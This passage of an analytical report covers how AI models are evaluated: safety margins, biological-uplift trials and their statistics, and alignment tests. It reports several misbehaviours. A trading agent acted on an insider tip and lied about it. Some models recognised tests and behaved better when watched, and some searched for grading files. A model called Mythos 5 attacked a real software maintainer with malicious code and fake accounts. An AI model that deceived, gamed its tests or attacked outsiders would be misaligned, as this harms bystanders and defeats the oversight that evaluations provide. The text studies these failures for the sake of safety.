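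In 2023, ARC Evals' agents failed all but the easiest tasks, and the main question was whether better elicitation would have helped them. By 2026, METR also had to build tasks that were long enough for the best models and hard to cheat on. Better elicitation couldn't solve that problem, since a model pushed harder to score well might cheat more. METR thought that prompts and the exact wording of instructions could affect how often models cheated.

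### Setting a safety margin

People who favoured early testing could accept nearly all of these criticisms and still use the results. They could treat a score as the least a model can do and, as Davidson and colleagues proposed, leave a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one considered hazardous.

METR has applied a similar idea to future models. After testing GPT-5 in 2025, it judged that further small improvements to similar models were also unlikely to create certain serious risks. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found that the model was a small enough improvement for the earlier judgement to cover. That judgement was useful because it still applied after OpenAI released another model.

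Choosing the size of a margin is much harder than agreeing to have one. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks and then set the permitted load well below that point. AI evaluators rarely know the most a model can do, but there are at least three ways they could estimate how far their results usually fall short of it.

Evaluators could look at past gains from new techniques. If such techniques often improve a model as much as training it with 20 times the computing power would, an evaluator could ask whether a model trained with that much would be dangerous. Answering this would require a good forecast of how the relevant ability grows with computing power. The gains that Davidson and colleagues collected came from ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they may be a poor guide to how much new techniques would improve a model's ability to help with weapons.

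An institute could also ask a second team to test the same model with more time and better tools. If the second team found little that the first had missed, a small margin might be enough. But GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 43% on the ARC-AGI puzzles shows how much the first team could miss. If the institute set a margin wide enough to cover such a gap, it would treat many harmless models as dangerous, and companies would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

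The third way is to hide known abilities in models, count how many the evaluators find, and compare the results with what users discover after real models are released. This would take longer, but it would measure the evaluators' own performance instead of assuming it matched someone else's.

The margin would also have to allow for errors in the test itself. The confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so its upper end was more than twice the central estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. A margin meant to cover future models as well would have to allow for rapid progress. METR's revised figures showed time horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate a fourfold margin would cover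 only about six months.

In 2023, leaving a safety margin below the level at which an ability became dangerous would have worked best for abilities still far from that level. If an agent could barely complete simple computer tasks, a better prompt was unlikely to enable it to copy itself across the internet, although further training might have brought it closer. A margin was harder to set for biology, because models already gave some expert-level answers and nobody had agreed how much help was too much.

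Nobody in 2023 had the data to justify a particular margin, and a regulator would have had to defend one to block a product. An institute that gave warnings could still have chosen a cautious margin, published its reasons, and widened the margin whenever users got more out of a model than the institute's staff had.

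## Whether the tests measured real danger

Even if evaluators had drawn out everything a model could do, they would still have had to work out whether those abilities made it dangerous. A model that answers every biology question correctly is dangerous only if its answers help someone do harm that they couldn't have done without it. Biological misuse is a good case to examine because several teams have run experiments on how much models help people with it.

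### From a test score to an attack

A model contributes to a biological attack only if several conditions are met. It must be able to produce useful information and must give it to the user. The user must gain more from the model than from a search engine and be able to apply the information in a laboratory. The user must also want to cause harm, obtain materials, escape detection and produce something that spreads. Each kind of test covers only some of these conditions.

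| Kind of test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Set of questions | What the model knows | Whether a user could obtain and apply the knowledge |
| Expert red-teaming | What the model will tell a skilled user | Whether the user could have found it elsewhere |
| Written tasks, with and without the model | How much the model helps people find information or plan | Whether they could do the practical work |
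| Laboratory tasks, with and without the model | How much the model helps people do practical work | Whether anyone would try, and whether an attack would succeed |

The UK AI Safety Institute's microbiology questions tested knowledge, and Anthropic's 150 hours with biosecurity experts tested output. Only the last two kinds of test measure uplift.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to model every stage of one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Multiplying these figures gave a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. If an AI system enabled an extra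 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan, he estimated that the chance would rise to about 1% a year.

The ranges around these estimates are very wide. Righetti's 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work, and their typical estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They could see his model, so their broad agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would have been. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave a government unsure of the risk, because nobody knows how many people would try.

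### Construct validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they cannot measure directly, such as how anxious a person is, which they have to infer from answers to questions. Construct validity is how well a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, treats a model's abilities as constructs.

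*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes several ways to assess construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure, and content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured. Researchers can also check whether its scores agree with those from tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and differ from those on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity).

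The British microbiology questions have good face validity as a test of knowledge but poor content validity as a test of danger, because they leave out practical technique and the user's ability to spot a wrong answer. They may also have weak discriminant validity. If scores in microbiology, law and history all rise together from one model to the next, the questions may be measuring general improvement more than anything specific to biological weapons.

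Raji, Bender and colleagues had made this kind of criticism in 2021. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, they argued that AI researchers were treating a few influential benchmarks as broad measures of progress towards general abilities, and that this raised problems of construct validity. Tests for dangerous capabilities have an advantage because "can break into this computer" is much easier to define than "can reason". But evaluators lose that advantage if they describe a set of biology questions as a measure of biological risk.

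According to *Measuring what Matters*, the problem has become more pressing because models now do so well on narrow tasks that evaluators are turning to tests of general abilities, and researchers disagree about what the results mean.

Another check is criterion validity, which often means seeing whether scores predict an outcome people care about. Driving examiners, for example, could look at whether people who pass have fewer crashes. Biological terrorism is too rare for this kind of check. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, cited a database that records 36 terrorist attacks with biological weapons in 50 years, out of 209,706 attacks of all kinds. Most of the 36 killed nobody. An experiment in which people attempt a harmless version of the work is therefore about the closest evaluators can get to a real outcome.

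### The experiments of 2023

The early experiments had no such comparison. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students who were not scientists had to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had given them information about several stages of the process. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified dangerous pathogens, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

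That conclusion is much too strong. An hour with a chatbot cannot show whether anyone could do the laboratory work, and the students might have found much of the same information with a search engine.

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues reported a more structured exercise in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. Its 17 participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. They used two versions of Llama 2, Meta's freely downloadable model: one with its usual safeguards and one that other developers had retrained to answer without them. The participants posed as terrorists and spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The safeguarded version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the other almost always tried to help. None obtained enough information,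 though one came very close.

The study by Gopal and colleagues was a useful test of safeguards, especially as retraining the model had cost only about $200. It did not measure uplift, because the participants had the original and retrained models as well as the web. The lack of a web-only group is a serious weakness, since such a group might have got just as far. Gopal and colleagues wrote that online sources and scientific papers already contained enough information for someone with the right skills to map out several routes.

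When participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked the retrained model for it themselves and found that it could answer. An expert red-team would have recorded that the model could provide the information, while an uplift study would have recorded that the participants didn't get it. Both results would have been correct, but the second is closer to what a beginner could do with that model in a few hours.

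RAND also released preliminary results that month, in the report that the House members later cited as an example of unreviewed research. Models had produced worrying answers to questions about planning a biological attack, but RAND said it remained to be seen whether they added to the threat from information already online. This conclusion was better judged than that of Soice and colleagues, and it describes fairly well what anyone could have known when Britain and the United States announced their institutes. The British institute found that models and web search often gave broadly the same level of information, which suggested a small effect, but it published no figures for this finding.

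### RAND's planning experiment

RAND published its full results in January 2024. Mouton and colleagues had organised 12 main teams of three people, who played attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility from 1 to 9.

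Plans from the teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for the internet-only teams. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning a biological attack.

With only 12 teams, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The published figures imply that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain would have had to be around 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only teams' average score, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

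The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. Another extra team, chosen for its skill at getting round models' safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues found that it succeeded mainly through careful reading of the scientific literature. Also, only four judges scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

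Because of its safeguards, one of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The result for that model is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could get from a version without safeguards.

The judges found none of the plans satisfactory, including those written without a model. This gives some reassurance that the task was hard in 2023, but the teams may have been less skilled than real attackers, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledged. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) criticised RAND's announcement that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state group. He thought this might be an overstatement because the experiment had covered only planning. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, and warned that the models' abilities were likely to grow.

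### OpenAI's trial and the dispute over significance

A few days later, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and half also used GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

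On a 10-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average than those without it, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 points among students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences were statistically significant.

That last claim depended on a correction for making many comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they run 20 unrelated tests on something that has no effect, they should expect about one to be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people. If it counted every combination, it would have had 50 tests and a threshold of 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference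 in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong statistical test. The correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who search many possible relationships without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have checked it with a single test. Marcus also noted that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each result were a coin toss. Each group had only 25 people, so the lack of a significant result could not show that the model had no effect.

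Marcus was right that total accuracy was the natural thing to test. Dividing the evidence among dozens of small comparisons made a real effect much harder to find. His other evidence is weaker. The same 25 biologists in each group did all five tasks, so the five results were not independent, and a slightly abler group could have come out ahead on every task. He also highlighted one task on which four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time, and picking out the most striking task is the kind of selection that the correction for multiple comparisons exists to prevent. Marcus also called for a larger study with a single test registered in advance, which would have settled the argument better than any new analysis of the same 100 people.

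OpenAI raised a more important objection to its own method. Strict significance thresholds guard against false alarms, but in a test meant to give early warning, missing a real danger is worse. By that standard, a consistent gain of nearly a point among biologists was a reason for another study, regardless of its p-value.

The trial does not establish that models help experts more than beginners, because it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having a different model. The biologists had a version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards.

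OpenAI also learned that step-by-step methods for creating biological threats were easier to find online than it had expected. This limits how much a model can add by supplying information. If 90% of would-be attackers could already find the information they needed, a model that raised the figure to 100% would increase the number who found it by only about 11%. The main obstacle would probably be access to a laboratory and the skill to use one, neither of which OpenAI had tested.

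### A trial in the laboratory

Researchers began to fill that gap in 2024. In July, a team at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory started assessing how well GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions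 to attempt five tasks that together modelled how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

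Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. They also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

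The participants' experience helps explain why the benefit was not larger. Models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences and materials, errors that beginners would struggle to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

These models had done very well on written tests, beating experts on some biology benchmarks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models would finish the central tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual result was far lower, so high scores on written tests were a poor guide to what beginners would achieve in a laboratory. This does not show that the models gave no help.

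### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without the model, p₂ is the rate with it, and 7.84 reflects 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold. If a model doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the calculation would be 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066², or about 320 people in each group. The table gives the approximate numbers for other effects.

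| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.9% (1.5 times) | 1,100 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% (2 times) | 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% (3 times) | 100 |
| 6.6% | 26.4% (4 times) | 50 |

Hong and colleagues had groups of 76 and 77 people, so the smallest effect they could reliably detect was between a tripling and a quadrupling of the success rate. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have required only about 75 people per group. Their main test looked only for an improvement, which lowers the number needed to detect a doubling to about 250 per group. They calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the rate when success is this rare.

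An official who learned only that the trial had found "no significant difference" should therefore change their mind very little. If they had thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely, they should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%.

The same data are better evidence against a large effect. They are compatible with models raising the success rate by up to about seven percentage points, but not easily with the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario. So the trial is somewhat reassuring if only a 10-point rise would be serious, and much less so if a doubling from a low level would be. The comparison is rough, because the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza and its participants were mostly undergraduates. But it shows why evaluators need to decide how large an effect matters before they run a trial. OpenAI said in 2024 that nobody yet knew what increase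 in access to information would be dangerous.

Recruiting 640 people, the obvious solution, would be expensive and slow. It could also be risky in experiments that use real information about weapons, because every participant learns something dangerous. OpenAI kept the number of participants low for that reason.

Evaluators can get more from a small trial by accepting more false alarms. If Hong and colleagues had accepted a 20% false alarm rate instead of 5%, their chance of detecting a doubling would have been roughly two-thirds. A 20% rate would be far too lenient for banning a model but reasonable for deciding whether to run a second trial. Researchers can also measure how far people get, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps, instead of counting only those who finish. An attacker who gets most of the way might succeed with more time, although partial progress is less direct evidence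 of danger than a finished product.

More participants would not have made up for the age of the models in the trial. Most dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do. Models that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, or people who are better at questioning them, could produce a different result.

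### What an institute could have claimed in 2023

At the end of 2023, an institute could have reported from direct observation that particular models answered many biology questions accurately, that their scores had risen quickly, and that users could get past their safeguards. It could also have said, as a provisional judgement, that the models seemed to add little to what users could find through a web search.

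In November 2023, evaluation science could not have supported a figure for how much AI models increased the risk of a biological attack, or a claim that the increase was negligible. Before its own study, OpenAI knew of only one that had compared using a model with using the internet. RAND ran that study, and its full results did not appear until January 2024. Both studies tested only written work.

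For each such study, the institutes could immediately have begun reporting the smallest effect it was likely to detect and the range of effects compatible with its result, instead of only "no significant difference". RAND's result would then have read roughly as follows: models from the summer of 2023 probably did not raise a plan's score by more than about a point out of nine, and nobody had tested the laboratory work. The evidence supports this summary, though it is less reassuring than RAND's press release.

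Quick tests would still have been necessary, because developers release new models faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their last session. An institute could have checked its quick tests with occasional trials, giving a model the written questions and also having beginners use it in a laboratory. In 2023 nobody knew how much a model's written score usually had to rise before people could do more with its help, but after several rounds of trials an institute would have had some idea.

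## Whether tests could show how a model behaves outside the test

A single success shows that a model has an ability. Claims about its tendencies are harder to support because they have to cover situations nobody has tested, including some that nobody could safely set up. A capable model might also behave well during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. These two problems made alignment evaluation the least mature part of the field in 2023.

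### Why tendencies are harder to test than abilities

A model's statements about being shut down are weak evidence of how it would act if it could keep itself running. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to give models convincing opportunities to misbehave and to test them in as many settings as possible. They also wanted research into how behaviour carries over from one setting to another. Evaluators could begin the two kinds of testing in 2023, but without that research they could not say how much a model's good behaviour in a thousand chat sessions showed about how it would behave when running a company's servers.

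Tests are less likely to reveal misbehaviour if a model can recognise them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. An evaluator who ran 100 tests would have about a 39% chance of seeing any misbehaviour, compared with 99% if the model never recognised a test. If the model recognised every test, running more would not help.

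When a model underperforms on a test of ability, evaluators can partly correct for this by fine-tuning it on examples of the task, which normally gets it to use whatever ability it has. This is less reliable if they have no examples and can only reward success, because a model that never succeeds is never rewarded. Fine-tuning does not work for tests of tendencies, because training a model to behave well in a test shows only that it can behave well, not that it will do so outside the test.

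A model could be almost impossible to catch if it misbehaved only after seeing something that evaluators could not easily fake. An extreme example is the prime factors of a huge number that nobody has managed to factor. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but no evaluator could produce them, because finding them can be beyond any existing computer. A less extreme example is years of a company's genuine emails, which would be hard but not impossible to fake.

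Shevlane and colleagues also warned that, over time, testing could select for models that are good at appearing well behaved. If developers abandon every training method whose models fail the tests, they will keep the methods that produce well-behaved models, but also any whose models only appear to be.

An institute could partly avoid these problems in 2023 by concentrating on abilities, but that approach would stop working as models became more capable.

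### Apollo's trading agent

At Bletchley, the British government showed one test of a model's tendencies, in which Apollo Research's trading agent acted on an insider tip in about 70% of runs and frequently lied about it afterwards. The agent's manager had put it under pressure by writing that the company was doing badly and needed a better next quarter. In one piece of reasoning, the model wrote that it could not admit to using inside information and should give an explanation that would not raise suspicion.

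Apollo Research later told NIST that it had checked this result by varying the strength of the prompts and adding safeguards to see how the behaviour changed. It also ran the test without the private scratchpad in which the model wrote its reasoning, because it worried that writing out thoughts might lead a language model to play a deceptive character. It ran a further variation in response to comments from other researchers. These checks were sensible, and most demonstrations of the time received fewer.

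The 70% figure comes from a test with one invented company and one kind of pressure, so a bank could not use it to forecast how often its own software would break the law. Apollo described its work only as an existence proof. The demonstration did refute the idea that telling a model something is illegal is enough to stop it, which was useful to know before letting such a model handle real money.

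### The charge of anecdote

By 2025, researchers had published many more demonstrations in which models lied, cheated or resisted shutdown. They often called this scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is one of the most thorough criticisms of this research. It compares the research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

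Those projects produced striking stories, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange.

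Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming had similar faults. It relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used words such as "pretending" that the results did not justify. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they reviewed had yet passed peer review, and most came from a small, close-knit group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon.

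Some of their examples are damaging. In a well-known paper on models that deliberately underperform, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to do so, so the result might show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although they might have been bad moves. In a study of blackmail, the researchers wrote a scenario that closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

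They are less fair about the TaskRabbit episode. They wrote that nobody outside could tell what hints the researcher had given, but ARC Evals describes the hints in some detail in its fuller account.

This criticism applies less to the trading agent than to most examples. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, and nobody had asked it to lie, so obedience does not explain much of what it did. It may still have been acting out a familiar story about a trader under pressure. A bank could lose its licence either way, but the distinction matters to an evaluator because behaviour that depends on a dramatic story may be rarer in an ordinary office.

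Summerfield and colleagues suggested a way to separate these explanations. If a model sometimes finishes its task and sometimes obeys an order to shut down, researchers could check whether it is just as inconsistent when two harmless instructions conflict, such as instructions to recommend different desserts. If it is, the shutdown result is better evidence of confusion than of a wish to survive. An institute could have started adding such comparisons in 2023, since they require no new science.

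They did not argue that scheming was impossible or that governments should ignore it. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to distinguish testing from real use among the dangerous capabilities to look for. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test. The usual score for this task is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

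Summerfield and colleagues objected to the conclusion that models "know" when they are in a test. A program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. By the same reasoning, a model that can classify a transcript as a test when asked may never consider, while working, whether it is in a test itself.

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models and 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older models. They also found flaws in the usual method. Every model they used as a judge tended to rate conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of transcripts could change which judge ranked highest. Questions that worked well with one model could work little better than chance with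 another. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but all 12 scores were far above chance.

Li and colleagues deliberately measured only the ability, and left open whether models use it without being asked. Evidence on this comes from what models write as they work. Anthropic reported that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 20.6% for experimental models trained by rewarding successful results. Some of these models searched for the files that would grade their work.

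Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, also reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and it answers much of their objection. Whether or not "awareness" is the right word, something about recognising a test changed the models' behaviour and made them look safer than they were.

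### A search for sabotage that found none

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. The model helps monitor or change the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself, and has chances to do the work badly on purpose. Another model plays the human colleagues and invents the results of any commands.

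The researchers separated two things that might reveal a test: an unrealistic environment and a suspicious task. To check the environment, they took ordinary programming tasks that the institute's staff had given to an AI assistant and reran them in the simulation. Anthropic's models could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the same models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was so sensitive.

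Souly and colleagues pointed out that this second kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, and may not matter if equally sensitive real work would make a model just as suspicious. That is right in principle, but nobody can check whether real work would have that effect until companies give models such work, and the test is meant to help decide whether they should.

The researchers found no sabotage by three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that staff checked was a false alarm. Two of the Anthropic models often refused to help, for example with research on reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, but they refused openly.

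This is fairly good evidence that the four models did not sabotage research indiscriminately. As Souly and colleagues acknowledged, it is much weaker evidence that a model would not do so when it was confident of escaping notice or when some unknown trigger appeared. Differences in access also limited the comparison between models. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the institute could not read its full reasoning, whereas it could read that of the Anthropic models.

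### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, the same institute was evaluating the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding harmful code in software that other people rely on. It sent a malicious change to a software maintainer, created fake accounts to press for its approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, but the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas".

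Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out whether the model had made an honest mistake. During long tasks, software replaces a model's earlier work with a summary, because the model can only process a limited amount of text. The researchers went back to the moment before the attack, added to the summary evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs they asked it directly about the maintainer.

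After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the rules. Yet it kept attacking in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When the additions also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. An evaluator who had relied on questions would have concluded that such a model had sound judgement. Shevlane and colleagues had made the same point about shutdown in 2023, when it rested mostly on argument. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models.

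Järviniemi and colleagues called the likely cause "motivated reasoning", the sort of phrase others at the institute had warned against. But they relied on more than an anecdote. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument, counted them in each model's answers, and found that Mythos 5 used the most and that all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Because the errors all favoured one conclusion, they need some explanation, even if "motivated reasoning" is the wrong term.

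The institute then ran 100 simulated cyber challenges to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

Anthropic's later models did better, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with a real target, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

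Järviniemi and colleagues recommended treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident is a strong argument for this rule, because Mythos 5 had said that a real person was simulated. The rule will produce some false alarms, but they do less harm than excusing behaviour that later occurs outside the test. The findings come only from cyber challenges and rely heavily on what models write about themselves, so they are little evidence of how the same models behave in other work.

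### Looking inside the model

Apollo Research told NIST that behavioural tests could not give much confidence that a model lacked a property. It hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would eventually provide stronger evidence. So far, interpretability has provided some useful information about whether models recognise when they are being tested.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six downloadable models as the models read pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used the average difference in activity between the two as a "probe", a simple measure they could apply to new prompts. At the best point inside each model, the probe scored above 0.7 at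 separating real conversations from test questions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

At least 93.9% of each model's answers did not mention tests, and the probe was almost useless for predicting which ones would. An evaluator therefore cannot treat an answer that doesn't mention the test as proof that the model has not detected it.

With a score just above 0.7, the probe ranks nearly three in ten pairs the wrong way round. It may also partly detect writing that looks like an exam, because benchmark questions differ in style from real conversations. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the signal inside four of the models, three mentioned tests more often, as predicted, which suggests that the signal can affect what a model writes. Even a perfect probe would show only that a model had recognised a test, and evaluators would still need to know how it would have behaved otherwise.

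Evaluators could try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes, as in the experiments Hobbhahn described. But changing a model's internal activity may have other effects. Strong changes made one of Heidari's models return empty answers. Hobbhahn also warned that attempts to reduce awareness might only make it less visible. Outside evaluators usually cannot try this on the leading commercial models because they lack the necessary access.

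Another approach is to build tests from real use. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own. This avoids inventing a scenario, but Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model still affected the judges after researchers had replaced several messages. The method also works best for common situations, whereas the most worrying opportunities for misbehaviour are rare or have not yet arisen. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) concluded that current benchmarks still pay too little attention to how models behave in actual use.

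None of this has closed the gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave outside them. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. That was the right decision for an adviser, but an institute with the power to approve models would also have needed a rule for models that nobody can assess.

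## Whether government testing would create false confidence

A weak government test could leave people worse off than no test, because companies, ministers or the public might rely on a clean result and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In 2023 Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might release risky models under a false sense of security.

Government testing would create false confidence if people thought a result showed more than it did and, because of it, took a risk they would have refused without the test. Overstated results are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that an overstatement changed a decision, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the test.

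### How a clean result can mislead

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a certain dangerous ability and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless ones. Then 855 harmless models pass, and the value of a pass depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models the test catches.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
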